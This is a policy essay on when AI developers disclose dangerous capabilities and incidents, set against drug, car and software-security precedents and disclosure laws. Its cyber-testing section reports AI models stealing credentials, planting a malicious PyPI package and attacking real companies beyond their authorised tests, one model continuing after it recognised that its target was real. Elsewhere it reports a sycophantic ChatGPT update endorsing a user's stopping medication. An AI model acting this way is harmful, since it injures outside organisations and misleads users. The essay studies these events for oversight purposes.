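In a 2016 review in the journal *BMC Medicine*, Igho Onakpoya, Carl Heneghan and Jeffrey Aronson found 462 medicines that at least one country had withdrawn between 1953 and 2013 because of adverse reactions. The median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and the middle half of the drugs took between one and 15 years. The delay didn't consistently get shorter over the decades.

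These hazards were mostly unknown at launch. After the first report, somebody knew, often the public as well as the regulator, because doctors publish such cases in medical journals, so secrecy can't explain all of the delay. A few sick patients don't prove that a drug made them sick, and withdrawing a good drug too early also does harm. The 1/(*N* × *r* × *p*) formula covers only the wait for the first report, and with medicines the longer wait seems to come afterwards.

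Still, the study supports listening to ordinary people's reports. In 72% of cases, the evidence behind the withdrawal was anecdotal, such as a doctor's description of a few patients. Only 43 of the medicines were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country, which suggests that news of harm spreads poorly between countries or that regulators weigh it differently.

The six-year figure probably understates how long drug hazards can last. The review covers only withdrawn drugs, so it leaves out any whose harm nobody has noticed.

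### ChatGPT's flattery

By comparison, people noticed the fault in OpenAI's April 2025 update almost immediately. The update, which reached ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, changed GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model, without changing its name. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too easily. People posted examples of it praising terrible business ideas and, more worryingly, supporting someone who said they had stopped taking their medication.

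OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and started restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

In an account published on May 2, OpenAI said that the update's automated evaluations had looked good and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests the company used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway. The hazard was thus partly known inside the company, but only as a vague complaint that the test results didn't support.

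OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little detail. Sam Altman posted briefly on X about an improved personality, but that gave people little to check. Users still found the fault. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so *N* was very large, and the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, so *r* was high. People also enjoyed posting the silliest examples, which raised both *p* and *q*.

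This is good evidence that a wide launch quickly exposes faults that everyone can see, but weaker evidence that it exposes dangerous capabilities. If the same update had made GPT-4o much better at designing a virus, almost none of those 500 million people would have noticed.

### One faulty test at four companies

In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' computers and nobody noticed for months. The models were taking capture-the-flag tests from Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for several developers. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. The test machines should have had no internet access, and the models were told in their prompts that there was none, but the machines were connected. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all attacked real targets.

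Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what its own models did:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain name matched the fictional target's. Over four runs it got hold of passwords and other credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, a public library of software written in the Python language. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans such packages for malware, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems.
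- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them on July 24. The two victims it managed to reach hadn't detected anything. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, but the removal didn't lead anyone to Anthropic. The people harmed were complete outsiders, and as far as anyone knows, their *p* was zero.

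On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its old test runs for similar incidents. It began on July 23 and identified all three incidents within a day. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI on July 29. Irregular says it had notified all the relevant developers by late July.

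One public disclosure therefore led to the discovery of break-ins at four companies in little more than a week. A private warning from OpenAI to its competitors might have had the same effect, but OpenAI would have had to guess who needed it, and Irregular, which turned out to be the common link, had nothing to do with the Hugging Face case.

#### Searching the logs

The incidents were rare. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, involved a break-in. Someone who picked 1,000 of those runs at random and read them carefully would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. For a 95% chance, they would have had to read roughly 55,000.

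So spot checks were unlikely to work, but a search for signs of internet access took a day. The records had been available for up to about three months, but nobody had a reason to search them. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

A separate incident suggests how much sooner a hazard can be found. The UK's AI Security Institute started a hacking test on July 25, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. Models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond what the institute had authorised. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another company's model had left in public view. On July 28 the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity about an hour later. Detection and containment took three days instead of three months, although the institute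 did not tell OpenAI until August 3.

Monitoring doesn't help if nobody acts on the warnings, and US congressman Greg Casar says nobody did in the Hugging Face case. In a letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026) writes that its agents first got past the company's internet boundary on May 26, and that its security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5. He says the tests continued each time. If he is right, OpenAI had its first warning more than three weeks before the public knew anything. Casar also complains that OpenAI has acknowledged earlier activities in May and June without saying how many.

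#### Who told the public, and when

Once the companies knew about the Irregular incidents, they took very different amounts of time to disclose them.

| Company | When it learned of the incidents | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 24, from its own search | July 30 |
| OpenAI | July 29, from Irregular | August 4 |
| Meta | Late July, from Irregular | August 5 |
| Google | Late July, from Irregular | September 18 |

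Google's case became public only because The Wall Street Journal reported it. In May, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one company's system, and entered two others with credentials it found in public repositories (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Google thought the hacks didn't require public disclosure, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026).

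Google contacted the affected organisations. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Google says no damage occurred and that Gemini stopped each time it identified the target as real. Irregular had fixed the faulty setup weeks before the story broke. On these facts, Google's seven weeks of silence probably didn't leave anyone's computers exposed, because the people who could fix the problem knew about it and publicity wouldn't have made them fix it faster.

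The public missed out on evidence about Gemini. Anthropic's report gave outsiders enough detail to compare three models, including the unflattering fact that Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic also promised a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI attack and said it was discussing an independent review with METR. Google hasn't said which Gemini model was involved, so customers can't tell whether they are using it, and researchers can't test whether it really does stop.

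When a reporter asked on August 7 whether any other clients had been affected, an Irregular spokesperson replied that they could not "go into further details" (Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). By its own later account, Irregular had already told Google by then. Its refusal isn't surprising, since a testing company that named its clients' failures without permission would soon lose clients. But journalists who had correctly identified the common supplier still couldn't find out how far the problem went.

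The staggered announcements also made the events harder to interpret. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that four developers losing control of four models would show what AI can do, whereas one badly configured test is a problem of managing suppliers. That is mostly fair, and according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed Irregular's misconfiguration from the start. But the misconfiguration explains only how the models got online. Several of them were then able to break into real companies, in at least two cases without the company noticing, which is also evidence of what the models can do.

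Victims can sometimes publish before the developer does. In October 2026, during another company's evaluation, AI agents probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff, but accessed no private data. Epoch AI published its own incident report, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026). Victims can warn others without a developer's permission, but only if they know what happened.

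### Cruise's missing twenty feet

Cruise, a self-driving taxi company that GM owned, knew about its crash within hours. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The taxi had recorded the whole incident. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on October 3, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. In those meetings, Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video, but the internet connection was poor and they didn't mention the dragging aloud. Cruise didn't tell journalists about the dragging either, and spoke mainly about the other driver.

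California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The following year, Cruise admitted to US prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

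In this case the firm knew about the hazard, which stayed at least partly hidden from its regulators for about ten days, compared with GM's 20 months. It came to light quickly because the crash was public and more than one agency was investigating, so one could tell another what it had seen.

An incomplete report can be worse than none, because a regulator that has been briefed may believe it has the facts and stop asking questions. The missing part, the 20 feet that the taxi drove with a person under it, was the most useful. It showed that the software could mistakenly pull over with someone under the car, which anybody judging whether the other taxis were safe needed to know.

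### How software differs from cars and drugs

The older cases suggest that hazards can stay hidden for years, but AI differs from cars and medicines in ways that could make the delays much shorter.

A provider can withdraw a model at once. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old GPT-4o for everyone, while GM had to persuade the owners of 2.6 million cars to visit a dealer. In the invented example, if the response takes a day instead of a week, 100 people encounter the fault after the first report instead of 700. Fast withdrawal makes a wide launch less risky than the car and drug cases suggest.

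But withdrawal works only for models that stay on the provider's servers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, people can keep running their copies. And unlike a car with a bad switch, which can't hurt anyone once it's off the road, a withdrawn model can still cause harm through what it has already produced, such as a stolen password or the instructions for a weapon.

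The provider can also log every use. GM had to piece together its defect from crash reports and lawsuits, but an AI company that knows what to look for can search its records for every earlier case, even those the victims didn't report or notice. This could be a large improvement for dangerous capabilities, which few people would report.

Checking a model's past behavior depends on the provider having the records and wanting to search them. OpenCode advertised that Ox Alpha's provider kept none of its users' data. If that had been true, it would have been good for privacy, but nobody could have gone back to check what the model had done. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents don't help much either, because a company can't report something it hasn't looked for. When only the provider has the logs, outsiders depend on it to show them the full record, as California's regulators depended on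 Cruise to play them the whole video after its crash.

Past hazards can also be harder to investigate in software than in physical products. The engineer in the Melton case could compare the old and new switches years after GM had quietly changed the design, because the old ones were still in people's cars and GM couldn't alter them remotely. An AI provider can replace a model for every customer at once and retire the old version so that no outsider can test it again. If someone later suspects that the old model was dangerous, the only copy may be on the provider's own servers.

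## When less publicity reduces harm

Publicity about an AI capability can be useful, as when the news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records, but it can also do harm. Rivals may rush to match the capability, and criminals may learn what to attempt. Either danger can justify some secrecy. But a developer can restrict access to a model, or withhold technical details, without hiding that the model exists, and the case for restricting access is much stronger than the case for hiding the model.

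### Racing between developers

Acceleration risk is the danger that news of a capability makes rivals move faster and take less care. OpenAI used the term in its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), worrying that a race would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner.

OpenAI asked expert forecasters, chosen for their track records, how various changes to the GPT-4 launch would affect this risk. They predicted that either waiting another six months or using a quieter communications strategy than the one for GPT-3 would reduce it. OpenAI didn't say how large either effect would be, and it called its approach experimental. Nobody can check the forecasts, because that would require rerunning the launch.

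OpenAI also cautioned that quiet communications do less to prevent acceleration when people can easily try a new capability for themselves, which it had learned from recent deployments. It didn't name the deployments, but ChatGPT fits the description. OpenAI launched it in November 2022 as a low-key "research preview", and many OpenAI customers were already using the model behind it, GPT-3.5. Millions of people tried it anyway, and competitors panicked.

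*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasted this launch with Anthropic's handling of its own chatbot. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 but held it back until another company had released a similar product. The paper treated this as a costly signal, an action that makes a promise more believable because it is expensive. The delay showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. Google, for instance, created a "green lane" to get products through its reviews faster. Helen Toner, a co-author of the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

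Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI by delaying Claude's release, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. But the delay didn't prevent a race, because OpenAI heard about Claude anyway. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI long running feud shaping the future of AI*, a Reuters story based on interviews with insiders, reports that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached Sam Altman in mid-November 2022. He told his staff to build a competing product as fast as possible, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later. OpenAI had been considering releasing a chat assistant in March 2023, so the rumour apparently brought the launch forward by three or four months.

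If this account is right, Anthropic's silence hurt the company and didn't prevent a race. The episode shows that a company can't rely on keeping a product secret from its rivals. It doesn't show that publicity would have been harmless, since an announcement in early 2022 might have started the same race sooner. A rumour may even be worse than an announcement in one way, since OpenAI was reacting to a product it couldn't examine and had to guess when it would launch.

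### When a safety warning speeds up a rival

A developer that finds a dangerous capability may want to warn people who could defend against it, but rivals can also infer from the warning that the developer is ahead. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) uses game theory to work out when such a warning does more harm than good.

The model has two AI companies and a group of defenders, such as software makers. The first company tests its AI and may find proof of a danger. It can publish the proof or say nothing, but it can't fake proof. If it publishes, the defenders reduce the danger. The second company then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up its research.

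The warning doesn't state how advanced the first company is. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the rival can make a guess. In Ding's worked example, 70% of the companies that find a danger are advanced, meaning that they have reached a milestone where a rival could still catch up. Once a danger is confirmed, speeding up costs the rival 6, including the extra risk of rushing. It gains 10 if the first company is advanced and nothing if it isn't. If *m* is the chance that a company issuing a warning is advanced, speeding up pays when:

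10*m* > 6, or *m* > 0.6.

If every company that found a danger published it, *m* would be 0.7 and the rival would always speed up. But an advanced company loses 3 from this, compared with 1 for a less advanced company, so advanced companies keep quiet more often.

Publishing brings a company a benefit *b* and has a cost that varies evenly between 0 and 12. If the rival speeds up with probability *x*, an advanced company publishes when its cost is below *b* − 3*x*, and a less advanced one when it is below *b* − *x*. The rival therefore believes that:

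*m* = 0.7(*b* − 3*x*) / [0.7(*b* − 3*x*) + 0.3(*b* − *x*)]

Suppose *b* is 4. If the rival always sped up after a warning, so many advanced companies would stay silent that *m* would fall to 0.44, and speeding up would leave the rival worse off. If it never sped up, *m* would be 0.7, and speeding up would leave it better off. In equilibrium, *m* is exactly 0.6 and *x* is about 0.61, so the rival speeds up after roughly six warnings in ten, even though it fully believes that the danger is real.

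In the example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders act on it, but a rival that speeds up in response raises the chance by 4 points. Warnings therefore reduce risk as long as *x*, the probability that a rival speeds up, is below 0.75. The table shows the results when publishing has a larger benefit and when defenders can be told confidentially.

| | *b* = 4 | *b* = 7 | *b* = 4, with a confidential channel |
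|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced companies that report a danger they found | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Less advanced companies that do | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

Warnings backfire in the middle column because the reward for publishing, *b*, is too large. Part of *b* is the company's own benefit from a lower risk of accidents, and the rest comes from outside, such as a subsidy or good publicity. Ding proves that without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always reduce risk on average in this model. A company that would suffer in an accident wouldn't pay to publish a warning if it expected the rival's reaction to cancel out the benefit.

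A company's willingness to warn that its model is dangerous is less reassuring if it can win customers by saying so publicly. Altman described Anthropic's presentation of Mythos as "fear-based marketing", though as a competitor he had an interest in making that criticism.

Adding a confidential channel makes the total reduction in risk more than six times as large, even though the channel reaches fewer defenders and each report lowers risk by only 2 points. Some advanced companies use it instead of publishing. The rival still believes that a company issuing a public warning has a 60% chance of being advanced, but it speeds up after only 8% of these warnings. If it sped up more often, all the advanced companies would report confidentially, and speeding up after a public warning wouldn't be worthwhile. This is good support for private reporting, though Ding assumes that the rival can't see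 the private reports. The numbers are also invented, and a small change in them can make a warning helpful or harmful.

Real warnings often reveal more than the model allows for. Anthropic published benchmark results alongside its warning about Mythos, so rivals could read about its progress directly. OpenAI expanded its programme for security professionals soon afterwards, but it had been running the programme since February. Ding accepts that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Mathematics offers a clearer example of a developer reacting to news of progress elsewhere. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough.

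### Telling the people who can fix a flaw first

Software security has a longer history of deciding who should learn about flaws first. In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, then waits to publish the details so that the maker can write a patch and users can install it. The usual delay is 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days from the patch if that comes sooner, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on the company's work with defenders.

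The deadline matters because vendors patch flaws more slowly when they don't expect public embarrassment. In a 2010 study of vendors' patching records, Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang found that public disclosure made a vendor roughly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Publishing at once would put the most pressure on vendors, but it would also tell attackers about the flaw before users had a patch. In an earlier model by Arora and other colleagues, the best delay is therefore long enough for the vendor to write a patch but short enough to make it hurry.

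Faster patches don't necessarily make software safer. In 2005 Eric Rescorla found no clear evidence that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improves software quality. Announcing a flaw can also leave users who don't install the patch worse off, because attackers learn what to look for.

AI makes delaying the disclosure of a software flaw a less reliable way to protect users. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit* that the delay works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the maker can fix it before someone else finds it, and attackers need a while to work out the flaw from the patch. AI agents can now find the same flaw cheaply and independently, and the time needed to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. A maker that patches a flaw without announcing it may therefore still show attackers where it was.

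### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic applied the same idea to a whole model when it released Claude Mythos Preview. According to the system card, early signs during training pointed to a very capable model, so Anthropic spent 24 hours on an alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. Internal use began on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the public announcement on April 7.

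In testing, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's maker, in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic decided to give the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Its safety policy didn't require this restriction.

Anthropic published a system card for Mythos, the first time it had done so for a model it wasn't making generally available. The card is 244 pages long, according to *The Deferral Trap*. In it, Anthropic describes the jump in hacking ability and admits that its models had in rare cases taken clearly forbidden actions, and that it had noticed some gaps in its testing late in the process. People who couldn't use Mythos could still learn roughly what it could do and what worried Anthropic.

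The six weeks before April 7 are harder to defend. According to Anthropic's risk report on Mythos, staff came to use the model heavily for coding and generating data, but the company's previous risk report covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. Some delay was unavoidable, since Anthropic had to learn what the model could do before it could warn anyone. But announcing that it was using a much more capable model would not have helped attackers.

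#### What the defenders fixed

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

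Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and published the following counts for the most serious flaws:

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people so far | 1,752 |
| Of those, real flaws | 1,587 |
| Of those, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers (including some unchecked) | 530 |
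| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic also says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but this average presumably leaves out the flaws nobody has patched yet.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed suspicious, and that Anthropic was asking everyone to trust it instead of releasing details. He also disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

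He has a point about trust, because outsiders can't check most of the ten thousand flaws. But publishing details of the unpatched ones would help attackers, and the 90-day period for the earliest reports wasn't over. His claim about Mythos's ability is weaker, because the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks. This is useful outside evidence, and the institute could produce it because Anthropic gave it access.

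The small number of patches weakens the argument for secrecy, though, because a head start only helps if defenders use it to fix flaws. Anthropic seems to have recognised this. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

#### Who got in

Choosing the defenders gave Anthropic a lot of power over other people's security. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). S&P Global reports that JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among about 40 companies. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* cites a report by the news agency AFP that all 40 came from the United States.

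Some of these choices are easy to defend. A flaw that Microsoft fixes in Windows protects people everywhere, including customers of banks without access to Mythos. But a bank also runs its own software, which Microsoft can't patch. The US Federal Reserve's vice chair said banks of all sizes were worried about access, according to GARP (2026), a professional association for risk managers.

Governments complained too. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers had met to discuss Mythos when no European government had access to it. The White House had meanwhile spent several weeks blocking Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations. On June 1, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join the programme.

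These arguments were possible because Anthropic had announced Mythos. If it had given the model to the same 40 companies in secret, they could have fixed the flaws in their software just as easily, but European ministers wouldn't have known to ask for access.

The restrictions also failed almost immediately. A handful of people in a private online forum got access to Mythos on the day of the announcement and kept using it, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They reportedly didn't use it for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through one of its suppliers. The public learned about this two weeks after it started, and only because a source talked to Bloomberg.

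### How long a head start defenders need

Landolt and colleagues have built a model of this kind of release. An AI company decides when to give a new model to defenders and when to give it to attackers. The two sides then race over flaws in software, one step at a time:

- **Defenders** find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take time to install it.
- **Attackers** find the flaw, build an attack and use it. If a patch has already shipped, they can also study it to work out the flaw.

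Each round lasts a week, and each side has a certain chance of completing a step in that week. With Mythos, for example, the chance of finding a flaw is 31%, so this step takes 1/0.31, or about 3.2 weeks on average. Using the paper's estimates for Mythos and for the older Claude Opus 4.6, the average times for a single flaw, if attackers don't wait to study the patch, are:

| Who has Mythos | Defenders ship a patch after | Attackers have a working attack after |
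|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Everybody | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defenders only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

When nobody has the better model, attackers are about a week and a half ahead of defenders. Giving it to everybody speeds up both sides but doubles the attackers' lead to three weeks. Defenders get ahead only when they receive the model first, and even then users need up to nine more weeks to install the patch.

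In the full model, with two flaws, an early release to defenders cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under a public release to 0.27. The best head start is 24 weeks. It is about half that for a single flaw, and it gets shorter if the company loses more money by waiting. Landolt and colleagues couldn't measure that loss, so the length is much less certain than the conclusion that defenders should go first. Giving defenders some head start was best in 80% to 95% of their simulations, depending on which models they compared.

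A head start of 168 days from April 7 would have lasted until September 22. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the US government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's next models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 30, which was exactly halfway through that period. The comparison is rough because Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new safety filter, while attackers in the head-start model get either everything or nothing.

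The weekly chances are also estimates. Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to play five kinds of security expert and estimate them from benchmark results. They also assume that defenders can see exactly how far the attackers have got, which real security teams generally can't. Their model includes only one AI company. If a competitor releases an equally capable AI system after a month, the head start ends then, even if the first company planned a longer one.

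In this case, people are protected because attackers lack access to the model, not because the model is hidden. The attackers could read all 244 pages of the system card and still need 11.7 weeks with the older model.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Repairs can take far longer in cryptography than in ordinary software. Two episodes in 2026 led to very different decisions about what to publish.

The first concerned HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. On July 28, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding it. The model took 60 hours and used about $100,000 worth of computing.

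Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each added bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

Even so, publishing the attack was safe because nobody was using HAWK yet. Its designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Keeping the attack secret would have protected no one, and HAWK might have become a standard.

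The second episode is harder to judge. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, The New York Times reported in early December that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

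The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, said that the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. It didn't announce a pause. It also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, which outsiders can't check without the details.

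The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser replied with *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing down research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The HAWK attack is evidence for her view. If one researcher with a good model could find it in 60 hours, another team with a similar model might find the next attack just as quickly and tell nobody. A pause would then hold back the people most likely to warn the public.

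There is still a good reason to withhold the details for a while. Companies can often patch a browser within weeks, but replacing a widely used form of encryption can take years because it's built into so many products, so defenders have reason to want a longer head start. But the warning can't be completely secret, because thousands of organisations need to know that they have to replace their encryption.

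### Hiding the details or hiding the capability

Attackers, rivals and defenders each get something different from what a developer reveals.

| What the developer reveals | Attackers get | Rivals get | Defenders and overseers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model exists, and roughly what it can do | Little they can use without access | A reason to speed up | A reason to prepare, and a company to question |
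| Details of unpatched flaws | Instructions for an attack | Little about how to build the model | A list of repairs |
| Access to the model | The capability itself | A product to study | A chance to test it |

The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold access to a model and the details of unpatched flaws, but usually not to keep the model secret. The main exception is when attackers could learn from the warning where to look. Saying that an AI model has found weaknesses in cryptography reveals little, but naming the exact scheme and the part that fails could save an attacker months. A developer can avoid this by disclosing the model and describing the flaw only in general terms.

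Acceleration risk is a better reason to hide that a model exists, since rivals react to its existence. But hiding it works only until word gets out, and staff, partners and investors all talk. OpenAI had heard about the first Claude within a year of its training. A company may gain a few months this way, during which outside researchers, foreign governments and the people who run water plants don't know there is anything to prepare for.

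Developers can also publicize a capability less without hiding it. The forecasters OpenAI consulted predicted that quieter communications would reduce acceleration, and a company can publish a plain system card without a launch event, a demonstration video or a claim to have beaten its competitors. CSET advises leaders to consider how and through which channels they reveal a capability, as well as whether to "conceal or reveal" it. In Ding's model, warnings backfire when the reward for publicity is too large, so an announcement that attracts little attention might be the safest kind.

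### Early warnings to governments

A developer could also tell a government about a dangerous capability before telling the public. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, Joe O'Brien and colleagues proposed a system for this in the United States in 2024. A central coordinator would receive evidence of dangerous capabilities through voluntary or mandatory reports from developers and others who find them. It would pass the important reports to agencies and companies that could respond.

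Suppose Corvid discovers in February that its internal model can break into the control software of water plants. It reports this to the coordinator, which alerts the software's maker and the water agency. By the time Corvid announces the model in April, the maker has had weeks to write a patch. Competitors have heard nothing official, and Ines, the outside researcher, can start asking questions without having put anyone at risk.

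This is close to Ding's confidential channel, which reduced accident risk so much because advanced companies could use it without alerting rivals. It would also help with internal models, which outsiders can't test. If an inspector inside the company finds a danger, someone still has to tell the people exposed to it.

The main weakness is that a government may have its own uses for a dangerous capability. The NSA protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft. Hackers published EternalBlue, the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed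 it.

A US coordinator might also warn American banks about a danger long before it warns European ones, much as the White House held up wider access to Mythos. Reporting to several governments would be fairer, but each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

A time limit would help with both problems. Software makers know that a flaw will normally become public after 90 days, so they can't put off dealing with it indefinitely. A coordinator could likewise publish the existence and general nature of each capability on a fixed date, and publicly explain any extension, while keeping the working attacks secret for longer.

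## What the law requires to be disclosed, and when

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to disclose some information about their most capable AI models. Depending on how they deploy a model, developers may have to publish a report or send one to an official in confidence, or they may not have to tell anyone.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
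|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Computing power used in training | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations for the strictest duties |
| New model | Public report at or before deployment | Same as California | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold; detailed report to the AI Office by market launch |
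| Internal use | Confidential summary every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Mainly the developer's general safety framework |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days | Report to the state within 72 hours | Report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

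Which duties apply to a model depends largely on how much computing was used to train it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. That is enough to trigger the EU's strictest duties but less than a fifth of the threshold in California and New York. A smaller model that is unusually good at hacking could fall below all three thresholds.

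Illinois has also enacted a law of this kind, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI.

### California's SB 53

Any developer that trains a model above California's threshold must publish a short report before or when it deploys the model. The report covers basics such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

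The same duty applies when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. But under the definition in AGORA's copy of the law, giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it.

Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Promises that used to be voluntary are therefore enforceable, although each developer still decides what to promise.

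Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law counts four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, changes or gets into a model's weights without permission, and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
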